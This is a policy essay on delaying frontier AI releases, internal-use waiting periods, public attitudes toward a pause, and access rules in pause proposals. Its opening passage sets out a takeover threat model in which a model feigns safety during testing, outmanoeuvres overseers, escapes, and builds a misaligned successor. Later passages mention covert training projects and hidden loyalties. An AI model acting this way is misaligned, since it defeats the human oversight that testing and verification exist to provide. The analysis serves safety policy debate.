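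A safety check before release may come too late for a model capable of taking over, even if no harm would occur until release. Such a model could pretend to be safe during testing, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Companies and governments in a race would badly want to use it before then. It might also escape or be stolen. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December the company and the government are deferring to that successor. Humanity doesn't die until 2030, long after anybody could have intervened.

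Delay also has drawbacks. It widens the gap between companies' internal models and public ones, so politicians and the public form their views from older models while company leaders see newer ones. It leaves fewer people with access to the strongest AI, and it postpones uses that could help, such as outside safety research and tools for reasoning and negotiation. Giving selected partners access reduces these problems only slightly, in the author's view, because it does little for general awareness.

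A release delay hides more when development is faster. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla's analysis suggested, a 105-day delay leaves the public with a model that can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the newest models can. If faster AI research cut the doubling time to two months, the public model would handle tasks less than a third as long. A delay that does little harm today could therefore hide much more once AI does most of the research.

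The author tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too. By that standard, the author would have released Mythos soon after training.

The second step of the argument is the weakest. A model has limited influence on its successor's goals when it writes code under close supervision, and a lot when it designs the training and judges the results. Anthropic's models are somewhere in between. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said this autumn it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, but Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successor without people. The takeover argument is therefore mostly about models that don't exist yet. The point about an uninformed public already applies, since people learned that OpenAI had a stronger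 unreleased model only after its agents attacked another company in July.

Several laws may widen the gap by attaching duties to release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before publicly releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act will require the same, and the EU AI Act sets conditions for the European market. Making developers liable for substantial harm could have a similar effect, because models used only by staff rarely harm customers. The author suspects that such policies may do more harm than good but is "far from confident". Removing the risk reports would leave outsiders less informed, but requiring them for internal use as well would avoid that without giving companies a reason to keep models private.

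### Misuse, defenders and rivals

Preventing misuse is the most familiar reason to delay a release. The author accepts that once models can help people cause a catastrophe, a delay probably reduces misuse for some weeks or months, but judged that Mythos was not yet that capable. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because people learn what the models can do from gradual releases, and more of them can prepare. In the longer run, the worst weapons may come from technologies that future AI invents, in which case how society handled AI overall will matter more than any single delay. The author also argues that defences against biological attack are probably weaker than those against hacking, but that a model's refusal to discuss dangerous biology hinders defenders less than a refusal to discuss hacking.

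Project Glasswing is the strongest example in favor of giving defenders time. Its members had about two months with Mythos Preview before a similar model went on sale. A developer could make such a head start permanent by keeping its public models well behind its private ones. The author concedes that this might be the best protection against misuse, but doubts that companies would keep it up, because they would lose a lot of revenue. If one of them stopped holding back its models, the public would face a large jump in capability and be less prepared for it than if the models had improved in small steps.

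A more serious objection to release, if the goal is a pause, is that public models help other developers with their research, both as assistants and through distillation. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of release but still guesses that the benefits are larger. Companies could perhaps keep those benefits and avoid the downside by releasing a model that won't help with frontier AI research. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, which at first gave worse answers on machine-learning research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* describes the anger that followed, including from AI policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the model so that it refuses openly or passes the request to a weaker model. Open refusals are fairer to honest researchers, but they also let a covert project learn which requests to disguise.

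An enforced pause would change this trade-off. The main argument against delaying releases is that companies use each internal model to build the next, and a halt to training would stop that. Competitors outside the pause could still learn from anything released. Withholding a model is therefore easier to justify during a pause that inspectors can verify than it was in June 2026, when the companies could train whatever they liked.

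Finally, delaying release may also delay development. The author thinks this very possible, and asks people who support release delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves. Anthropic's conduct offers some support, because it gave safeguards work to staff who could otherwise have worked on the next model. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled its safeguards staff by taking people from other teams. By the end of November, Constantin reports, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

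But this is one company, and Amodei gave better protection of the weights and better alignment as separate reasons for postponing pretraining. OpenAI's 13-day delay apparently had no such effect. OpenAI halted development in July because of the attack on Hugging Face, not because of the release process.

### Waiting 14 days before using a model for research

In November, Anthropic also adopted a rule about internal use, which none of the summer's restrictions had deliberately addressed. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use older models for that research, and the rule as worded would let them study the new model's safety from the first day.

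The wait is meant to keep a model from being used to develop its successor as soon as it is finished. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He calls Anthropic's version an experiment that may grow. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

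The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing. Suppose that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing the ability to stop its AI. The rule then buys

6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. He considers even this generous, because it assumes that research stands still during each wait and that six generations remain.

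The assumption that research stands still matters a lot. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

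A simple calculation shows why. If a new model would make research s times as fast as its predecessor does, a wait of w days costs only

w × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With s = 1.5, chosen for illustration, a 14-day wait costs 4.7 days and a 60-day wait costs 20. Over six generations that comes to 28 days and 120 days, whereas Häggström's method would give 84 and 360. Neither version of the wait would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, though he does propose a separate principle of pacing the frontier alongside it.

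Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, while Amodei would like everybody to wait 60 days but won't do so alone. Amodei in effect replies that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone soon loses its influence over the rest. If so, a long wait at Anthropic alone would delay Anthropic more than it delayed AI overall, though it might still persuade others. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it slowly if negotiations then failed.

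The rule also depends on Anthropic's judgement, because the company decides which models advance the frontier and when training is over. The rule's wording leaves open whether staff may use an almost finished version before then. Outsiders would not see when the 14 days start or end. The embedded evaluators now working with Anthropic could check both dates if they had access to the right records.

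### Releasing models before using them for research

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a different proposal in a footnote. Once models can do all or nearly all of AI research, companies should release each one to the public before using it for that research themselves. The aim is for a model's first real work to be less consequential than designing its successor. A model too dangerous for either use might be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or be stolen.

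The two rules can be roughly compared using Mythos. In the table, Anthropic is assumed to have finished training the model on 24 February, the day internal use began, and the arrival of Fable 5 counts as the public release.

| Rule | Earliest use for capability research | Head start over the public |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February | 105 days |
| 14-day wait | 10 March | 91 days |
| 60-day wait | 25 April | 45 days |
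| 90-day wait | 25 May | 15 days |
| Public release first | 9 June | None |

Anthropic's rule would have removed about an eighth of the head start. Since November the company has combined that rule with an open-ended pause on releasing new frontier models. A model it trains now could therefore be used for capability research after two weeks, but the public would not get it until the filters are ready. This may well reduce misuse, but the order is almost the reverse of what the author recommends.

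A rule that companies must release a model before using it for capability research would make any delay in release delay that research too. If Anthropic needed three more months to make a model safe for customers, its researchers would also have to wait three months to use it, and a government that blocked a release would also slow development. The rule would be easier to check than a waiting period because everybody can see when a model goes on sale. Inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody had used it for capability research before then.

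The proposal would also give companies a strong new motive to declare their models safe early, because a company could get its best research tool only by selling it. Competitors would receive the same tool on the same day, which would reduce the concentration of power but speed up everyone who is behind. A company could also technically comply by releasing a heavily restricted version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while its researchers used the unrestricted one. The public would then know the model existed and have most of its ordinary abilities, but still couldn't see how well it did AI research.

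Neither rule covers models that are finished but unreleased when a pause begins. If companies keep these models private, a later covert project inside one of them could start from a model that outside testers have never seen. Releasing the models would let developers outside the pause build on them too. A government that preferred to keep them private would need inspectors to check how the companies were using them.

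## Does everyday use of AI build support for a pause or resistance to it?

Some supporters of a pause doubt that withholding a model from ordinary consumers makes a pause harder to achieve, as long as outside researchers and campaigners keep their access. The usual answer is that people take the risks of AI more seriously once they have experienced what it can do. Watching an AI agent do a day's work may make them worry about their jobs, or about AI that hacks or improves itself. Without that experience, they can more easily dismiss a whistleblower's warning as hype, and are less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

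Daily use could instead build resistance to a pause. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work, pays for it and perhaps enjoys its company has something to lose from restrictions, and a business built around the same model has more to lose. If this effect outweighs any support that daily use creates, each new user makes a pause slightly harder to enact.

### How many people want a pause?

Polls in the United States show broad support for slowing AI development. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (Verasight, 2025) reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. That December, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and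 advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

Opinion had changed little by autumn 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, which is the main reason President Trump gives for not slowing down.

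Support depends on what the alternative is. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that its September poll showed Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey described in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban on more powerful systems. These answers are compatible with Verasight's, since a temporary pause is a way of slowing down. Verasight's question also included no downside for respondents. A pause that made chatbots more expensive, or capped the chips available to run them, might poll worse.

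### Do heavy users answer differently?

Few surveys report both how often people use AI and whether they want a pause. The most useful is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it had an interest in the result. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

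The survey also ranked the approaches that each group supported most. Among people who had never used AI tools, or had used them only once or twice, an immediate pause came second, behind slow and heavily regulated development. Among monthly, weekly and daily users it did not reach the top three, which were all forms of regulation. A ranking doesn't give the level of support, so most daily users may still have favoured a pause. But 39% of them supported unrestricted development, which put them among the groups most open to it. (Some must have supported regulation as well, since people could back more than one approach.)

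Unlike frequent use, greater knowledge of AI was associated with more caution. The survey tested people on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 71% thought that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, or should be developed only once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, compared with 45% of the lowest scorers. The highest scorers used AI about as often as everyone else, so they do not seem to have gained their knowledge through frequent use.

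Two surveys from 2026 compare heavy users with adults in general. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,501+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* covers 1,501 adults, whom Morning Consult questioned online in May. Its heavy users are the 18% who use AI several times a day. The sponsors of the network's awards gala include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 adults questioned online in July, 27% of whom use AI every day.

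| Survey | Question | Heavy users | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington AI Network | Trust an AI company's chief executive more than their member of Congress on AI regulation | 44% (34% trust Congress more) | 26% (34% trust Congress more) |
| Washington AI Network | Support a local AI data centre | About 67% | 34% |
| Rutgers | Are worried about AI | 48% | 50% |
| Rutgers | Say they understand the basics of how AI works | 82% | 59% |
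| Rutgers | Average score when judging 12 statements about AI | 49% | 48% |

Daily users are about as worried as everyone else, but heavy users are much more willing to let the companies set the rules. That combination could weaken a pause more than indifference would, because a worried user who trusts Anthropic or OpenAI may be content to let the companies control the pace. However, neither survey broke down answers about a pause by how often people use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of adults overall wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

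### Why the gap doesn't show that use changed anyone's mind

People choose whether to use AI, and those who like it are more likely to start. Suppose a town has 400 enthusiasts and 600 sceptics. Half of the enthusiasts and 80% of the sceptics support a pause, and nothing changes their minds. If 60% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the sceptics use AI, the town has 360 users, of whom

(240 × 0.5 + 120 × 0.8) ÷ 360 = 60%

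support a pause. Among the 640 non-users, 72.5% do. A pollster would find a gap of 12.5 points even though using AI had no effect on anybody.

People who don't use AI do seem to choose not to. The Next Web (2026) reported Pew Research Center figures showing that 51% of American adults did not use chatbots, and that 60% of those gave lack of interest as the reason, rather than lack of access or ability. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) looks for a link between AI use and attitudes in an earlier Pew survey, and because of this self-selection it presents its analysis as exploratory, not causal. Controlling for age, income and politics helps, but it can't remove differences in enthusiasm that existed before people started using chatbots.

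Trends over time have the opposite problem, because they seem to show that using AI makes people more hostile to it. In Rutgers' surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure is 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use rose while opinions of AI worsened. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% in a year.

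But much else changed in those two years. People heard about job losses, data centres and, by the end of the period, the attack on Hugging Face and the AI employees' open letter. People who have never used the technology can also turn against it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after chatbots became popular. The share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, in scenarios such as setting insurance premiums, which have little to do with using ChatGPT.

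Studies that follow the same people over time get closer to an answer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose in the later part of the study, while both their positive and negative feelings about it faded. This small study suggests that people can come to need AI without liking it more, and can stop worrying about it without being reassured. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger panel of 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart, about their use and perceptions of language models. With data like these, researchers could compare people who took up AI during the year with similar people who didn't. Adding a question about a pause would make this the most direct test short of an experiment.

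### What happened when researchers assigned people to use AI

Experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning who uses AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the best one for this purpose, run in Britain in July 2023. The researchers gave 1,041 working-age adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Then they asked everyone about AI, jobs and politics.

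The people assigned to use ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of AI. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits from AI. Their fear of losing their own jobs did not change on average, but they supported government retraining programmes more strongly. Haslberger and colleagues interpret this as concern for other workers from people who expected to do well themselves.

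This is limited evidence against the idea that trying AI makes people want to restrain it. The survey took about 28 minutes, and participants answered the questions right after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account. The question was about limits on using AI, and a person could easily oppose those while supporting a halt to training stronger models. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, notes that ChatGPT was new in mid-2023 and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and spreads through workplaces.

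*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrower effect from a smaller experiment. In April 2023, some of the 220 participants talked briefly to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made them less afraid of that chatbot and more realistic about its abilities. It also made them less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but it had little effect on their views of more abstract uses and did not change their hopes for AI's effect on society. People may not connect a pleasant chat with whether companies should build superintelligence.

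Reading about AI may change people's views of it more than using it does. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American online workers and randomly chose whether an algorithm or a human assigned their tasks. Being assigned tasks by an algorithm affected how they worked but not whether they supported AI in public policy. Some tasks involved classifying experts' comments about AI's benefits or dangers. Those comments shifted workers' views, even when they contradicted the workers' earlier beliefs, and the effect was still present days later.

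If people come to support a pause mainly through news and argument, closing consumer access would not weaken the campaign much, as long as journalists and independent researchers could still test the models and publish their findings.

The experimental results and the trends can both be accurate. Suppose that starting to use AI lowers a person's support for restrictions by 10 points, the top of the British range. A rise in the share of Americans who have used AI from 50% to 72% would then lower national support by only 2.2 points (0.22 × 10). A summer of alarming news could easily outweigh that. Even if support fell by 10 points across the whole population and opposition rose by the same amount, Verasight's majority would still be 57% to 26%, down from 67% to 16%.

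None of these experiments used anything like the agents of late 2026. People might find an agent that does a week of somebody's job frightening as well as helpful, unlike a program that rewrites an email. The evidence on this is indirect and mixed. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski et al., 2026) found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, whether or not they used it at work. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, argues that heavy use convinces people the threat to them personally is real, rather than reassuring them. Researchers could settle some of this cheaply by repeating the British experiment with a current agent and adding Verasight's question.

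### Attachment to a model that already exists

The clearest case of users resisting a restriction involves GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that had become too flattering in the spring of 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a working tool, and others that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

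The episode shows that a fairly small group can make a company reverse a decision, at least for a while. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. But the protesters were self-selected, and nobody knows how many other users agreed with them or even noticed. Close attachment to a chatbot also seems unusual. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. The Next Web puts the figure for companionship at 4%.

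The protesters were also objecting to the withdrawal of an existing model, which most pauses would not involve. OpenAI had replaced an old model with a newer one, and they wanted the old one back. A pause that froze development would have suited them. The customer who sued over the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was likewise trying to keep a model that was already on sale.

Attachment would become a serious obstacle if a pause had to remove models from use, for instance because a better training method had shortened the breakout time. Governments would then be asking users to give up models, which users have already resisted. This would affect a very large number of people. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion a month, though many people will be in both counts.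 Work creates a more practical dependence. In Rutgers' survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for their job and 31% said the job required it. Those people might support a withdrawal in principle, but their employers would have to find another way to get the work done.

### Money that depends on better models

Businesses that use AI and investors who fund it have different interests in a pause. A law firm that drafts contracts with Claude can keep doing so if development stops. It may even welcome a few years without changes to its software. Its AI supplier would keep the subscription income and save the cost of training the next model.

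Investors have usually paid for more than that. A standard way to value a company whose profits grow steadily is

value = P ÷ (r − g),

where P is next year's profit, r is the annual return that investors require and g is the rate at which profits grow. With r at 10% and g at 7%, the company is worth about 33 times its profit. If a pause cut expected growth to 2%, it would be worth 12.5 times, a fall of more than 60%, without losing a single customer. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why shareholders could fight a pause that users barely noticed. The shareholders include AI companies' own staff, and the companies can afford to lobby.

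Debt makes the problem more urgent, because borrowers owe interest whether or not better models arrive. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, those bonds would cost them $15 billion a year in interest. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made trouble in one part of it more likely to spread. It also said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

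Some of this debt would be safe in a pause, because customers would still fill many of the data centres it paid for. The debt most at risk is for capacity that will pay off only if future models attract far more demand, or for clusters intended mainly for training. Lenders with enough of it could tell a government that a pause would cause a financial crisis, and they might be partly right. Their argument gets stronger each year that borrowing continues. That is a reason to agree on a pause earlier, or to announce it well in advance so that companies stop building for models they won't be allowed to train.

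Some people who want a pause hope that development would slow without a treaty if companies kept withholding their best models. Investors might conclude that the technology is too dangerous to sell widely and stop funding it. But the same danger would strengthen the military case for AI, and a government persuaded by that case could fund the laboratories itself. The laboratories would then depend less on customers, and the public would probably see even less of their work.

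Companies can also win some support by offering local benefits. In Washington AI Network's survey, Americans initially opposed a local AI data centre by 47% to 34%. When the question added benefits including lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs and school funding, 50% were in favour and 24% against. Advocates of a pause have no obvious equivalent to offer a town that was expecting the jobs.

### Two lawsuits over the same warnings

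Organised groups on both sides of the argument went to court in the autumn of 2026. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call to slow down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers argue that competitors may not jointly decide to improve a product more slowly.

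In the other case, filed on 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

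Company leaders' public statements are evidence in both cases. An executive who says AI is dangerous risks a complaint like the subscribers' if he or she wants to slow down together with rivals, and one like the nonprofits' if the company carries on. Executives could most easily avoid both by saying less about the danger, but that would deprive the public of some of its most persuasive warnings.

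Neither case shows what users in general want. A few subscribers can sue without the support of the other billion users, and Public Citizen did not poll chatbot users before filing. The subscribers' case does show how everyday use can create new opposition to a slowdown. Even if every current model stayed on sale, paying customers could claim that a slowdown denied them improvements they would have received.

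The threat is greatest for pacing by private agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A pause that Congress wrote into law would be much less exposed, since companies would be following the law rather than a deal with each other. Opponents would then have to persuade voters or lawmakers, and current polls suggest they would start with minority support.

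## What access rules do pause proposals choose?

Anyone drafting an AI pause has to decide what people may still do with AI while it lasts. Today's chatbots could stay on sale or be withdrawn, and researchers could publish freely, only with permission, or not at all. The drafter also needs rules for model weights that people have already downloaded, for new releases, and for who may inspect data centres.

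Three pause proposals set very different access rules. MIRI's draft treaty would keep current AI services running but restrict research. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve deployment as well as training. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) would open almost all AI research to the public but tightly restrict access to model weights.

### The deal in Plan A

Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

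Under the deal, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move both into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips and thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the whole world then stops new training runs while governments negotiate. In the story, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029.

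After that, Plan A is closer to pacing than to a pause. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek resume training under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate, and everyone in the world can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stays for some years at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that even under this ceiling, only 8% of Americans still do paid work by then.

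The group doubts that a permanent halt would last, so it doesn't recommend one. Arms treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, chips and algorithms keep improving, and a country could be training a secret model on the 1.5% of chips that nobody found. The group estimates that such a project would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Plan A is therefore meant to finish the safety work before then.

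It also calls for building many more data centres, which would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. To limit that danger, the scenario proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, each country can quickly seize the other's chips, so each destroys its own first. The group's Thomas Larsen accepts that the building programme makes sense only if fast progress brings large benefits and if both verification and destruction are reliable.

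### Answers for everyone, weights for nobody

Plan A has three fixed requirements for access. The United States and China must be able to verify compliance without trusting each other, the weights must be safe even from foreign intelligence agencies, and consumers must keep their access to frontier models. Plan A calls direct access perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading a summary of its test results. This is the strongest form of the scrutiny hypothesis, since the public would be using frontier models rather than models that are months older.

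The plan separates data centres that serve the public from those that do research. Anyone can send a request to a public-serving data centre, but only answers from approved models can leave it. The research data centres keep the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details in a database that no human can read. Almost everything else is open, including code, experiments and the reasoning that AI models write down. The public can buy computing time at the research data centres and run their own experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as a company's researchers.

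To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second and publishes a copy of everything that goes out. A thief using the whole connection could extract a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes) in 16 days, but the theft would be visible to everyone. If the thief could hide the weights in only 1% of the traffic, extracting them would take more than four years. Astral Codex Ten expects theft over the network to take decades, which would be true only if the models were larger or the thief could use even less than 1% of the traffic.

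Weights need this protection because they would save a covert project most of the computing. A project with only a published training method would still have to find the chips to use it. The proposal's main concern is very capable models. At the scenario's default pace, AI would go from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence in only two months.

Access to a model's answers can partly substitute for access to its weights, because a developer can distil a model from its answers. The governments in the scenario reduce this problem by agreeing that public models should be bad at AI research. That would make the models less useful to a covert project, but ordinary users would also learn less about the ability that matters most to a pause. For information about it, they would have to rely on outside researchers who had bought time in the research data centres.

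### How much research should the public see?

The authors considered four arrangements and made rough guesses about how much progress in algorithms would leak under each. They stress that they are not security experts.

| Arrangement | What the public sees | New training? | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not the weights | Yes | About 67% |
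| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, possibly with parts removed | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay inside | Yes | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | There is no large-scale research to see | No | Not applicable |

Consumers could use AI under all four. Under filtered transparency, the methods leak mainly through researchers who remember them after they leave. Algorithmic security is meant to prevent this by keeping people inside the data centre and cutting off their communication, so everyone outside has to trust the auditors inside.

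Suppose that algorithms under the deal double training efficiency every year for five years. If a covert project obtained 67% of those five doublings, as under total transparency, it could train a model with about a tenth of the computing it would otherwise need. It would need about a fifth if it obtained 47%, as under filtered transparency, and about three-fifths if it obtained 14%, as under successful algorithmic security. The project would therefore need about twice as much computing under filtered transparency as under total transparency, and about six times as much under successful algorithmic security. The authors doubt that anyone could keep algorithms secret so well, and would rather slow the discovery of new ones.

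They accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. A government that wants to know whether a new model is safe now has to ask the company that built it. If the research were public, academics and competitors could check the company's safety argument, and far more people could work on alignment. A company would also have less reason to look for a dangerous new method, since its competitors would get it immediately. Anyone who trained a hidden loyalty into a model would leave a public trail. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

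The proposal also acknowledges drawbacks. If companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them. The leading companies would lose their main advantage over competitors, so they and much of the US government would probably resist.

Some readers think the plan calls for publishing far too much. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese officials inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. The commenter pointed out that Google gave away the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by publishing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that such secrecy would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objected that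 if officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could secretly run it. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups, but not from the two governments best able to run a covert project.

### Keeping the services but closing the research

The last arrangement in the table, a shutdown of large-scale research, resembles MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues see legitimate reasons to keep running existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT. The draft would let member countries keep AI chips if they are supervised, but deny chips to countries outside the agreement. Its commentary suggests that members could also cut off those countries' remote access to AI models. Public use therefore supports the pause by giving countries a reason to join, but the draft gives ordinary users no role in checking compliance.

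The draft is much stricter about research. It would restrict work on better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Outsiders could still test existing models, but a safety researcher might need permission to pursue a better way of training them.

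The public would also see little of the evidence. The technical body would share everything it learned with the United States and China, but would share details more widely only if its director thought this necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. If someone suspected a secret site, the two governments would have to agree on an inspection, and the host country would then have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

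Scher and colleagues note that 50 to 100 models already exceeded their training limit by mid-2025, and that many of these had open weights. They concede that nobody can stop people from using the open models, so their draft limits how much further people may train them. Because the draft has no article on releasing weights, a company could apparently publish a new model that it had trained within the limits.

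### Approval before deployment

PauseAI's proposal predates the other two, and its October 2024 version is only a few pages long. It would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until someone could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion weights, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would also have to approve smaller training runs, perhaps for any model with more than a billion weights.

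Deployment would also need approval. Independent testers would first try to make a model misbehave, and the agency could approve it only if they found no dangerous capabilities. The rule would also cover models that companies had finished but not released when the pause began. But the proposal doesn't specify whether models already on sale would need approval. Nearly every model that people use in December 2026 is more capable than GPT-4, so if the rule applied to all of them, the agency would have to test or switch off many services.

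The agency would also struggle to approve open weights, because its tests would not cover changes users make later. A cautious agency might therefore refuse most strong open models, even though the proposal includes no explicit ban.

PauseAI's position on publishing research is closer to MIRI's than to Plan A's. PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient ways to train and run models, because such methods might one day make it possible to train a superintelligent system on a home computer.

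| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hosted models | Stay available in monitored data centres | Stay available if inspectors can verify what the chips are doing | Unclear whether they need approval |
| Weights already downloaded | The ban covers new releases; monitored data centres run only approved models | People may use them, with a limit on further training | No rule |
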